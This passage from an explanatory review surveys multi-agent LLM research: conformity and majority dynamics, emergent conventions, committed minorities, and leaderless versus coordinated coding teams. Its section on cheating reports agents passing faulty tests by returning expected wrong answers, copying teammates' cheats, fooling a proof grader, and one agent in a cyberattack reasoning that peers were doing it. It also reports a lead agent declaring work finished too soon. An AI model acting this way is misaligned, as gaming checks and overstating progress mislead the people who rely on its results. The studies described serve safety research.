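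Suppose 60% of the agents hold k, so m is 0.2.

| Majority force β | Chance that the next agent picks k |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 4 | 83% |

At β = 1, a 60% majority attracts 60% of choices, just enough to sustain itself. When β is below 1, the majority attracts a smaller share than it has, and the group slides back to an even split. When β is above 1, the majority grows. At β = 2, for example, it goes from 60% to 69%, then 82%, 93% and 97%.

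The majority stops growing when the agents' choices keep it at the same size, which happens when m = tanh(βm). For β = 2, the solution is about 0.96, so about 98% of the agents hold the same option. An even split also solves the equation, but it doesn't last. Any chance imbalance grows, so chance decides which option wins.

### How large a group can agree?

Getting the last 2% to join takes a stronger majority force. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent disagrees with probability 1 − P(1), which is roughly e^(−2β). A group of N agents therefore has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. That number falls below one when β is greater than (ln N)/2, where ln is the natural logarithm. This threshold for β is 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000.

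With β at 2, a group of 50 has about one dissenter on average, so there will soon be a moment when everyone agrees. A group of 1,000 has about 20 dissenters and will practically never agree completely. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia calculate that the time to full agreement grows logarithmically with the group's size above the threshold and exponentially below it.

For most of their models, β also fell as the group grew. Each model therefore has a critical group size, where its falling β meets the rising threshold. The critical size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size tested. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* compares these figures with Dunbar's number, the 150 to 200 people with whom a person can supposedly socialise without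 rigid rules. The comparison is loose because people have to maintain relationships, while these agents only had to read a list of letters.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier. The newer reasoning models for which *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* found no size limit, such as Claude Opus 4.8, follow slim majorities equally well however long the list is. GPT-4o's majority force still fell as the list got longer, but it stopped falling when the prompt included the total for each option. The paper concludes that GPT-4o's limit lies in reading the list, but that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o had no such trouble when asked only which option was more common. It can apparently count the list but doesn't reliably do so when asked only for its opinion.

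The paper puts GPT-4o's critical size at about 900 instead of 80. The two figures are not comparable, because the paper defines critical size as the size at which β falls to 1 and even partial agreement disappears.

A third set of measurements supports this. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini in groups of 20 to 500. The majority force stayed level or rose slightly as the groups grew.

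These results are compatible with the earlier finding that honest agents often fail to agree on a number from 0 to 50. Those agents had 51 options and had to guess one another's next move, while an agent here sees the full count for two options and only has to follow it. Having only two options may not be enough to produce agreement, though. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), agents in a network chose between red and blue, with preferences split evenly. Most of the open models formed smaller groups of one colour when neighbours could communicate than when they could not.

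### When the majority is wrong

Following the majority does no harm in the first experiment because neither letter is a wrong answer, but it could do harm in real work. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* gives the example of programming agents that keep choosing an inefficient function because it is already common in the code they share.

Models can follow a majority even when it is obviously wrong. Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people gave obviously wrong answers to fit in with a group. In one task, a model sees a line and picks which of two others has the same length. According to Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, the models were always right when they answered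 alone, but began to make mistakes when the prompt said that a group had picked the wrong line. They conformed more to groups of "scientists" or "judges" than to groups of "kids" or "chatbots".

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues asked what happens when agents have a preference of their own. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels" or "cats" and "dogs". The formula needs one more number, h, for the model's bias:

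P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

A positive bias h favours the first option. If most of the group holds the second option, the majority force opposes this bias and can outweigh it.

Suppose β is 2, h is 0.2 and the first option is the safe one. In an evenly split group, an agent picks the safe option 69% of the time, so the group ends up safe. But if 95% of the group starts on the unsafe option, m is −0.9 and the next agent picks the unsafe option 94% of the time. The group then stays at about 94% unsafe, although every member still has the same preference for safety. The group recovers only if less than about 72% of it starts on the unsafe option.

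A stronger preference for the safe option removes the trap. When that preference, h, is 0.3, an agent in an evenly split group picks the safe option 77% of the time, and the group recovers from any starting split. But the trap returns if the majority force, β, is also stronger. When β is 4 and h is 0.5, agents in an evenly split group pick the safe option 98% of the time, yet a group that starts almost entirely on the unsafe option stays there. Larger models within a family tended to have a higher β, so they may be easier to trap unless their preferences are stronger too.

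For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs had values of β and h that make such a trap possible, compared with about 60% for a small Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 mini. To check the theory, the researchers started groups with 95% of agents on the option they were biased against. The theory correctly distinguished the groups that stayed there from those that recovered. Gemma groups could stay stuck on "biological sex classification", even though they moved to "gender self-identification" when they started evenly split. However, they always returned to "renewable energy".

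In the study, "misaligned" describes any group that ends up against its own bias, which is a much weaker standard than harmful behaviour. Many of the pairs are political disputes in which neither side is the unsafe one, and a few are matters of taste, such as coffee or tea. The experimenters also created the contrary majorities. Agents saw a list without any reasons and had to answer with one of the two options, mostly with the model's reasoning switched off or set to a minimum. The experiment is good evidence that the trap exists, but it doesn't show how often a working group would fall into it.

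A group may converge on a false claim even without a bad start. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that discussion led groups running on four of the eight models tested to agree confidently on false claims, regardless of which agents could talk to each other. This happened with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 but not the 3-billion version, so a larger model is not always safer.

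### Conventions that nobody chose

A group can also settle on one option when its members meet only in pairs and never see a majority. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. Software paired two agents at random, and each picked a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five meetings, and its instructions did not mention a larger group.

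Groups running on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all settled on a single letter within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 reached a convention about as quickly.

The letters were equally good, but groups settled on some much more often than others, partly because some models preferred certain letters from the start. A group could also develop a preference when its individual agents had none. With only Q and M to choose from, a Llama 3.1 agent picked M 50.8% of the time in its first meeting, which is not statistically different from an even split, yet groups favoured M.

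The preference came from the way agents reacted to failure. After one match, an agent almost always repeated its letter, and after one mismatch it almost always switched. After two mismatches, the agents no longer treated the letters alike:

- An agent that had played M and then Q, failing both times, returned to M 85% of the time.
- An agent that had played Q and then M, failing both times, returned to Q only 45% of the time.

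By their third meeting, agents picked M 56% of the time overall. This made matches on M more common, and each match made the players more likely to pick M again. A safety test with one question for one agent would miss this bias because it appears only after the agent has failed to match with others.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with four models and eleven pairs of words. Some groups amplified their members' preference, some developed a preference where members had none, and some reversed their members' preference. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay". Agents on all four models started with almost the same leanings between "her" and "his", yet Qwen and Phi groups converged on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups converged on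 "his".

Larger groups were more predictable. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was 2 agents for one combination of model and words and about 10,000 for another, so a designer who tests ten agents may learn little about how a thousand will behave. For the largest groups, the researchers drew each choice from probabilities measured beforehand, because running thousands of models would have cost too much. As in the previous study, "misalignment" here means a difference between a group and its members, and is not directly about human values.

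### How many members can overturn a convention?

Once a group had settled on a letter, Ashery and colleagues added a committed minority, agents that always played the other letter. If there were enough of them, everyone else switched. The share needed depended on the model and on which letter the group already used. It ranged from 2% for Llama 3 70B, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67% for Llama 2 70B, which is a majority. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was 25%. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

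The share of committed agents needed to change a group's choice can depend as much on the direction of the change as on the model. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) calculated this share for very large groups choosing among words for emotions. With a DeepSeek model, 3% of the agents could move the group from one word to another, but moving it back took more than 63%.

A group can keep a new opinion after the agents that caused the change have left. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary ones that supported "gender self-identification". The ordinary agents switched, and they kept the new opinion after the stubborn agents left. The stubborn agents had pushed the group past the point where its own majority could sustain the new opinion. With "renewable energy", even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. The researchers warn about "small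 numbers" of hostile agents. This fits some opinion pairs, for which fewer than 10% were enough, but in their main example the stubborn agents made up 41% of the enlarged group.

Committed agents do not always persuade the others. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, making 10% of the agents stubborn hardly moved the average opinion but stopped most groups from agreeing. The share of groups that reached consensus fell from 100% to 0% with Llama and from 91.4% to 9.9% with Mistral. The result probably differs from the naming game because agents in that game have only two words and lose points whenever they fail to match, so a mixed group lowers its members' scores. Without that pressure, a few hostile agents may find it easier to block agreement than to steer it, as the single Byzantine agent did in the number game.

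### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested behaviour that the agents' instructions forbade, unlike choices of letters or opinions, which have no consequences. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. In 17 experiments, agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code for particular test cases, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

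When agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of everyone's code from the previous round. The record labelled code "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

This comparison may exaggerate the effect of seeing a cheat, because nobody assigned the cheats at random. Agents that saw one were working on problems where a teammate had already found a way to cheat, and those problems may have been easier to cheat on. Another experiment avoids this bias by varying the number of accepted cheats in the record.

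| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single example therefore has a large effect. But 44% of the gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated without any example, compared with 7% when working alone. Vaid traced this to a badly chosen sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from a team's instructions and left the record empty, 4 of 68 did. In the first live teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy, and the cheating then spread through the record.

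Agents probably copy a teammate's cheat both because its acceptance suggests that cheating is allowed and because it shows them how to pass the test. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, which supports the first explanation. Agents also cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. But most agents copied even a cheat labelled "rejected", probably because it was the only code in view that passed the faulty test.

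Exposure also affected agents' behavior on the next task. When agents went on to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. The difference shrank to 39% versus 32% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Vaid tested whether cheating would spread through 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Among the ordinary agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first of two problems, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds.

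Some agents must have cheated without a bad example nearby. In the first round after the planted cheat, only the cheater's six neighbours had seen it, but about 21 of the 191 ordinary agents in a network (11%) cheated. Another experiment suggests that failure by honest teammates can lead agents to cheat, since 14% cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail and none did with an empty record. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so a cheat that spreads on one task may not spread on another.

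The total of 20,111 agents counts an agent again in every round, and 80% of it came from one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, far more likely to copy cheats than GPT-5.5, so a model's resistance may depend on its version or on the set-up.

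Agents outside the laboratory have shown similar behaviour. Redwood Research quotes the reasoning of an agent involved in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes bad behaviour that seems to have spread through a message board, but cautions that it is unclear how strong the effect was. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may only have encouraged those that were already close to misbehaving.

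### Which remedies did researchers try?

Warnings from honest agents worked best, as long as they came early and in the right place. The table shows the share of agents that cheated in Vaid's tests. Rows are for gpt-5.6-luna unless they name another model.

| Remedy | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| One warning in the team chat, cheat unlabelled | 64% | 21% |
| Two warnings in the chat, cheat unlabelled | 76% | 3% |
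| Honest agent's note in the shared record, cheat accepted | 96% | 93% |
| Line saying that an audit reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| Note admitting that the test was faulty | 95% | 81% |
| The same note, gpt-4.1 | 86% | 44% |
| Statement that the record is only for information, gpt-4.1 | 86% | 80% |

Chat warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 82% of agents still copied a cheat labeled as accepted, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label. In the networks, warnings from the honest agents kept cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings.

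Rejecting cheats was not enough to stop later agents from cheating either. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Agents can still copy a rejected cheat if they can see it. Vaid suggests removing rejected cheats from the record, which nobody has tested, and labelling code "accepted" only after it has passed hidden tests. Hidden tests should help most, because they would stop the system from approving the first cheat.

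Majority-following calls for different precautions. GPT-4o followed the majority more closely when it was given the totals, so designers who want independent answers should hide the count until every agent has chosen. Voting before talking helps for the same reason. Hiding the count wouldn't help agents that need to read one another's code. For them, it matters more who is allowed to remove a bad example.

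In a study by Paglieri and colleagues, reported by the technology site tbreak, AI agents proved mathematical statements and shared their methods in a common library. After the agents had genuinely solved 37 problems, one found a way to fool the automatic grader, and its trick helped clear the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected by auditing the false proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no tools to stop the exploit. In a peer group, the power to withdraw a false result has to come from the group's rules. For example, two independent objections could suspend an entry until a check is complete. Hostile members could abuse that rule to block honest work, so the number of objections required would have to exceed the number of hostile members the designer expects.

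## Do groups without a leader do better or worse than groups with one?

Groups without a leader do about as well as groups with one when their members can see each other's work, and much worse when they can't. The task often matters more than whether the group has a leader, because some tasks suit any group and a single agent does better on others. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where tests can check the result.

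### Two coding projects without a coordinator

In January 2026, Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, described how its agents had built a web browser from scratch. The first version of the system had no coordinator. Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents were equals and shared one file. Each agent read the file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its own status.

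If two agents write to a file at the same moment, both may claim the same task. Cursor tried to prevent this with a lock, which an agent had to take before changing the file and release afterward. Only one agent could hold the lock at a time, so the others had to wait their turn. But agents held the lock too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without taking it. Even when the lock worked, twenty agents got through only as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

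Cursor then replaced the lock with a check that rejected an agent's change if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. None of them took responsibility for the whole browser, and the project went long periods without progress. The company then switched to planners, which create tasks, and workers, which carry them out. The new system wrote more than a million lines of code in about a week.

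A month later, Carlini of Anthropic reported in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents had successfully written a compiler without a coordinator. A C compiler turns code in the C language into instructions a processor can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. But it relies on GCC, a standard compiler, for one step in starting Linux on PC processors, and the programs it produces are less efficient than GCC's even when GCC's optimisations are off.

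Carlini's agents also used locks, but each task had its own lock. To claim a task, an agent created a text file named after it, such as "parse_if_statement.txt". If two agents tried to claim the same task, the second had to pick another. Cursor's agents had to queue for the same lock even when claiming different tasks, but Carlini's did not.

The agents shared both the locks and the code through Git, a program that tracks versions of files. Each agent worked on its own copy of the project. When it finished a task, it fetched the other agents' changes, merged them with its own and sent the result back to the shared version. If one agent changes line 10 and another changes line 200, Git keeps both changes. If both rewrite line 10 differently, Git reports a conflict that someone has to resolve, whereas a CRDT would combine the edits automatically.

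Working on separate copies and merging them suits code. Escriva points out in *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem* that most edits to code are local and a line usually corresponds to a unit of the program. But separate copies only postpone conflicts until the merge. Carlini reports that conflicts were frequent and that Claude could resolve them.

### Why did only one of them work?

Neither project was a controlled experiment, so we can't say exactly why one leaderless group succeeded and the other didn't. The locks are one likely reason, and the tests are probably another. A C compiler comes with large collections of test programs whose correct results are known, so the agents had a list of separate tasks and could tell when each was done. Browsers have such collections too, and the programmer Willison has argued that they make building a browser much easier. But Cursor's early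 instructions were to implement the specifications, and Lin says in *Towards self-driving codebases* that this was so vague that the agents went deep into rarely used features.

The compiler project ran into trouble when the agents could no longer divide the work into separate pieces. Compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, is one large task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one. A lecture at UT Austin cites the project as an example of how a single dependency can block a whole team.

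Carlini got the agents making progress again by splitting the task. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with Claude's compiler. If the kernel failed, the bug had to involve the files Claude's compiler had compiled. The agents could then work on different files and find different bugs.

Carlini also gave some agents special jobs, such as removing duplicate code, reviewing the design and writing documentation. No agent coordinated the others, but Carlini did part of a coordinator's work.

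The choice of model also affected the results. Carlini had tried the same project with earlier Claude models, and Opus 4.5 could not produce a compiler that handled large real programs. Cursor used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 for most of its work after finding that Opus 4.5 tended to stop early. Stopping early did less harm in Carlini's project because the software started a new session whenever an agent finished.

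Having a leader solved only some of Cursor's problems. In one version, a single lead agent had to plan, assign tasks, review code, merge changes and decide when the work was done. It began to pause at random, do the workers' jobs itself and declare the project finished too soon. Another version sent every change through an "integrator" agent, which became a bottleneck for hundreds of workers. Cursor removed it and settled on a design in which a main planner can hand parts of the project to subplanners, and workers do not communicate with one another.

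Adding planners recreates the problem of a peer group, because the planners have to coordinate with each other. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, July 2026) compares how Cursor's earlier planner-and-worker system and a newer one rebuilt SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. With the model Grok 4.5, the team stopped the earlier system within two hours, after it had produced three separate packages for the same query language and more than 70,000 merge conflicts. The newer system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. Among other changes, its planners recorded design decisions in shared documents, and a neutral agent resolved conflicts. Leaderless groups can use shared records too, so part of the improvement may depend little on having a leader.

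### Peers and coordinators on the same budget

Kim and colleagues compared leaderless and led groups under controlled conditions. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and architecture, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The most capable of these were from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. There were five architectures:

- a single agent;
- isolated agents, whose outputs the system joined without comparing them;
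- peers, who read one another's messages over several rounds of debate;
- a coordinator with agents that reported only to it;
- a hybrid, with a coordinator and some messages between the other agents.

Every architecture had the same total token budget, so each agent in a group could use fewer tokens than an agent working alone. The table shows average success rates on five of the six tests. The last column shows relative change, so the 9.2% gain on web browsing is only 2.9 percentage points.

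| Test | One agent | Coordinator | Peers | Peers relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% | +74.5% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% | +9.2% |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% | +5.6% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% | −5.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% | −41.5% |

Peers and led groups differed by at most 5 points, while one agent and a led group differed by as much as 28.6. Whether to use a group therefore mattered more than whether to give it a leader. The small difference on software repairs is weak evidence, because each combination of model and architecture attempted only 20 repairs. On the sixth test, which involved command-line tasks, a coordinator cut the success rate from 34.4% to 27.8%.

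Financial analysis suited groups because one agent could study company filings while another followed regulatory news. The planning test was harder to divide. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and made the wall. A group with a leader assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to handle the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Only the third job was worth assigning, and the discussion used up tokens the agents needed for planning.

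Kim and colleagues found that using a group tended not to help when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Groups of peers were an exception on the workplace tasks. If this pattern holds for newer models, groups should lose their advantage on many of these tests but may keep it on harder ones.

The study also used the agents' logs to estimate "error amplification", or how much extra work coordination failures caused. A single agent scores 1.0 by definition. Isolated agents scored 17.2, peers 7.8, and groups with a coordinator 4.4. A coordinator that checks every contribution seems to catch more mistakes than peers who can challenge one another. For example, agents left out information they needed in 11.2% of cases with peers and 8.3% with a coordinator.

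Isolated agents failed 63.0% of tasks, compared with 53.7% for led groups, 53.4% for single agents and 52.3% for peers, so the error amplification figures do not mean that isolated agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Error amplification also did not predict success once the researchers accounted for other measures of coordination. It is therefore weak evidence that a leader makes a group's final results more reliable.

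### Taking turns

Peers can also work one after another, each seeing what the others have finished. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared this with three other ways of dividing up work. In the pilot, eight agents running on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, worked on business problems such as planning a change of security systems or settling a dispute between executives.

| Protocol | How agents get their roles | Score |
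|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | Each reads the finished work of those before it, then picks a role or sits out | 0.724 |
| Coordinator | One agent assigns roles, and the others work in parallel | 0.640 |
| Announced intentions | All announce a role at once, then choose again after reading the announcements | 0.510 |
| Simultaneous choice | All choose at once, knowing only the roles from earlier tasks | 0.503 |

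Scores run from 0.25 to 1. Dochkina calls the fixed order a hybrid because the designer decides who goes first, but it counts as a peer group here because no agent assigns work or overrules another. The best and worst of the four protocols were therefore both leaderless. When agents chose at the same time, several often took the same role because they couldn't see what the others were doing.

The comparison with the coordinator is not entirely fair. The coordinator's workers ran in parallel and could not read one another's finished work, while agents in the fixed order could read what earlier agents had written. The fixed order may have done better because of that extra information, and a coordinator whose workers took turns might have done equally well. The fixed order is also slower, since its eight agents work one at a time.

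The fixed order still scored higher than a coordinator when the 16 agents ran on stronger models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it scored 0.875 and the coordinator scored 0.767. Among open models, the scores were 0.829 and 0.738 with DeepSeek v3.2, and 0.800 and 0.713 with GLM-5.

Dochkina also argues that only strong models benefit from organising themselves. In a test with eight agents, Claude scored slightly higher when agents chose their own roles than when the roles were fixed (0.594 against 0.574), while GLM-5 scored lower (0.519 against 0.574). The idea is plausible, but two models are too few to show how strong a model must be to benefit. In the larger comparison, GLM-5 gained almost as much from the fixed order as Claude did, and the fixed order also did best with GPT-4.1-mini, a much weaker model. The protocol may therefore matter as much as the model's strength.

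Some groups developed a shallow hierarchy that nobody had asked for. Dochkina measured its depth as the longest chain of agents that depended on one another's work. The average depth was 1.22 for simple tasks and 1.56 for the hardest, and it reached 2.0 as groups grew from 4 to 64 agents. The paper describes this as at most two layers of management, but an agent that writes a budget from another's cost estimates depends on that agent's work without taking orders from it. The results show some division of labour, but they don't show that a leader emerged.

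All the scores came from AI judges, GPT-4o or GPT-5.4, which rated answers to invented tasks for accuracy, completeness, coherence and usefulness. Dochkina acknowledges that these judges may prefer long answers, which could favour the fixed order if its later agents add to what earlier ones wrote. Some scores are also hard to believe. In a separate experiment with assigned roles, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.971 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 0.689. Dochkina thinks the fixed structure held Claude back, but the judge may also have rewarded something other than good work.

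*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which used program tests instead of an AI judge, also found that taking turns works well. Two agents received separate requests for the same program. Some requests conflicted. For example, one user might want a list sorted without regard to capital letters while another wants it in descending order. One command can do both, but each agent may replace the existing command with one that does only what its own user asked for. Other requests were complementary, so the agents' code had to fit together.

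The table shows how often the final program satisfied both users. The open-model figures are averages over six combinations of model and coding tool.

| Set-up | Conflicting, Claude Opus 4.8 | Conflicting, open models | Complementary, Claude Opus 4.8 | Complementary, open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 60% | 86% | 72% |
| Coordinator with two subagents | 58% | 46% | 77% | 59% |
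| Two agents taking turns | 54% | 60% | 77% | 71% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 19% | 57% | 53% |
| Two at once, with messages at checkpoints | 22% | 27% | 71% | 64% |

Agents that took turns did about as well as agents with a coordinator when using Claude, and better when using the open models. Agents that worked at the same time did far worse, especially when the requests conflicted. In 58% of the failures on conflicting requests, each agent's code passed its own tests but no way of merging the two satisfied both users. Complementary code often merged without a conflict and then failed because the two halves used different names or data formats.

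Exchanging messages helped the agents only a little. They usually discussed the right things but read messages too late or failed to do what they had agreed. In some runs, each agent left the merging to the other. Telling each agent exactly what the other's user wanted raised Claude's success on conflicting requests to 56%. Much of the problem, then, was that the agents did not learn enough about each other's requests in time.

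Giving agents more information can also do harm. When agents taking turns could see who had made each earlier edit, they overwrote each other's work in 30% of handovers, compared with 15% when they saw only the current files. They often treated the other agent's edits as failed attempts at their own task. Without that history, they sometimes accepted the same code as part of the program and built on it.

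### Peers with a shared task list

Taking turns becomes impractical in a large group, because in a group of 100 the last agent would have to wait for 99 others. A shared task list lets peers work in parallel and still see one another's progress. Mao, Gu and colleagues built such a system, DeLM (*Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, 2026). It resembles Cursor's first attempt but worked much better.

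Any agent can add a task to the list, and the first agent to claim a task gets it. An agent can have only one unfinished claim at a time. The agents also record findings, failed approaches and usable code in a shared log, even before a task is complete. The software tracks which agents are still running. If one stops before finishing, another agent that needs the result can build it, so an abandoned claim does not hold up the group as a forgotten lock did at Cursor.

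The researchers compared two DeLM agents with a single agent and with a main agent that could create and direct subagents. They used ten long tasks from each of two programming benchmarks and ran each task three times.

| Benchmark and model | One agent | Main agent with subagents | Two peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6-Astra | 71.7% | 71.7% | 85.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
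| DeepSWE v1.1, GPT-6-Astra | 88.3% | 90.0% | 98.3% |
| DeepSWE v1.1, Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.7% | 50.0% | 88.3% |

The peers were also faster and cheaper than the led groups. On Terminal-Bench with GPT-6-Astra, they took 17.5 minutes and cost $13.65 per task, compared with 20.0 minutes and $25.80 for the main agent with subagents. Subagents often repeated parts of one another's work because they could not see it. In one run with Claude, the main agent spent 73% of its time waiting for its subagents.

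These are some of the best results for peers running on leading models, but DeLM avoids the hardest part of working together, which is agreeing on a single version. The agents in the study by Mediratta and colleagues had to do this, whereas each DeLM agent submits its own complete program and the score is the average of the submissions.

Another reason subagents scored low on DeepSWE with Claude is that the software stopped them after the main agent had waited ten minutes, and many runs ended without a finished program. Claude Code, the tool that ran them, also has an experimental "agent teams" feature with a shared task list, messages between agents and file locks, as Osmani explains in *The Code Agent Orchestra*. Mao and colleagues tested ordinary subagents instead, so the result does not show how a led group would do with better ways to share its work.

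The agents needed to see who was doing what. When the researchers hid this information, two agents took longer than one, because they claimed overlapping work and noticed only after both had spent time on it. Adding agents increased speed but did not always improve accuracy. With four agents instead of two, Terminal-Bench scores fell by 3 to 4 points, probably because each solution used more code that its author had not written.

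### What do the studies mean by "decentralised"?

The results seem to conflict partly because researchers use "decentralised" for very different arrangements. For each arrangement, the table shows what agents could see of one another's work and how well they did compared with a group that had a coordinator.

| Arrangement | What agents could see | Result against a coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's first system | Claims and status in one file | Worse, but not measured |
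| Debate (Kim and colleagues) | Messages from every other agent | Close on all five tests |
| Simultaneous choice (Dochkina) | Roles from earlier tasks | Worse |
| Fixed order (Dochkina) | Finished work | Better |
| Two at once, unaware (Mediratta and colleagues) | Nothing | Much worse |
| Taking turns (Mediratta and colleagues) | The files as the other left them | Similar or better |
| DeLM (Mao and colleagues) | Claims, findings and partial work | Better |

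Leaderless groups did best when agents could see each other's actual work, and worst when they saw none of it or only claims and roles. This pattern comes from comparing studies with different tasks and models, so it is suggestive at most. But DeLM's test of hiding other agents' activity is consistent with it, as is the difference in results between taking turns and working at the same time in the study by Mediratta and colleagues.

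The meaning of "centralised" varies too. In *Proxifield* (2026), the coordinator collects every worker's plan and sends back instructions, but a worker may ignore them. This coordinator has less power than Cursor's planners or the main agent in Claude Code. A designer should therefore check what the agents can see and who can overrule them before relying on either label.

### When does each form work better?

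A coordinator is most useful when many agents need to change the same thing at once. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) simulated up to 32 agents rewriting one file at the same time. Without coordination, n agents produced n − 1 conflicts. Warning them about overlaps did not help, because the warnings arrived after the edits. A planner that scheduled the edits beforehand prevented every conflict. When the tasks depended on one another but did not run at the same time, the warnings worked as well as the planner. The scenarios were scripted, so they show what scheduling can prevent, but not how well a model would schedule the edits.

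Cursor found that a coordinator also helps when a project needs someone to take on its hardest parts. A good set of tests can partly replace a coordinator by showing the agents which parts are still missing. That probably explains why Carlini's agents managed without a planner until they reached the kernel.

It is unclear whether the coordinator or the workers should run on the stronger model. On web browsing, Kim and colleagues found that strong workers mattered more than a strong coordinator. Cursor's SQLite project cost $1,339 when Claude Opus 4.8 planned and a cheaper model, Composer 2.5, did the work. Using GPT-5.5 for both cost $10,565 and gave similar quality. The project's detailed manual may have made the workers' job easier, since a planner could turn it into precise instructions.

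Peers have an advantage when a coordinator might misread the situation. *DynaHMRC* (2026) describes a team of robots whose central planner misjudged how far the work had got. All the robots stood idle, and the team was slow to recover a missing object. Robots in that study generally did better when they made their own plans and consulted the team only occasionally. In another robot study, however, the leaderless design came last.

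Many designs fall between groups with a leader and groups without one. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 settings between full central control and full decentralisation. In the decentralised groups, each agent could do a task, split it or pass it to another agent. At the intermediate settings, a coordinator first divided the problem, then sent each part at random to either a led group or a decentralised one. All the agents ran on Qwen3-Next-80B.

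| Test | Fully central | Fully decentralised | Best intermediate setting |
|---|---|---|---|
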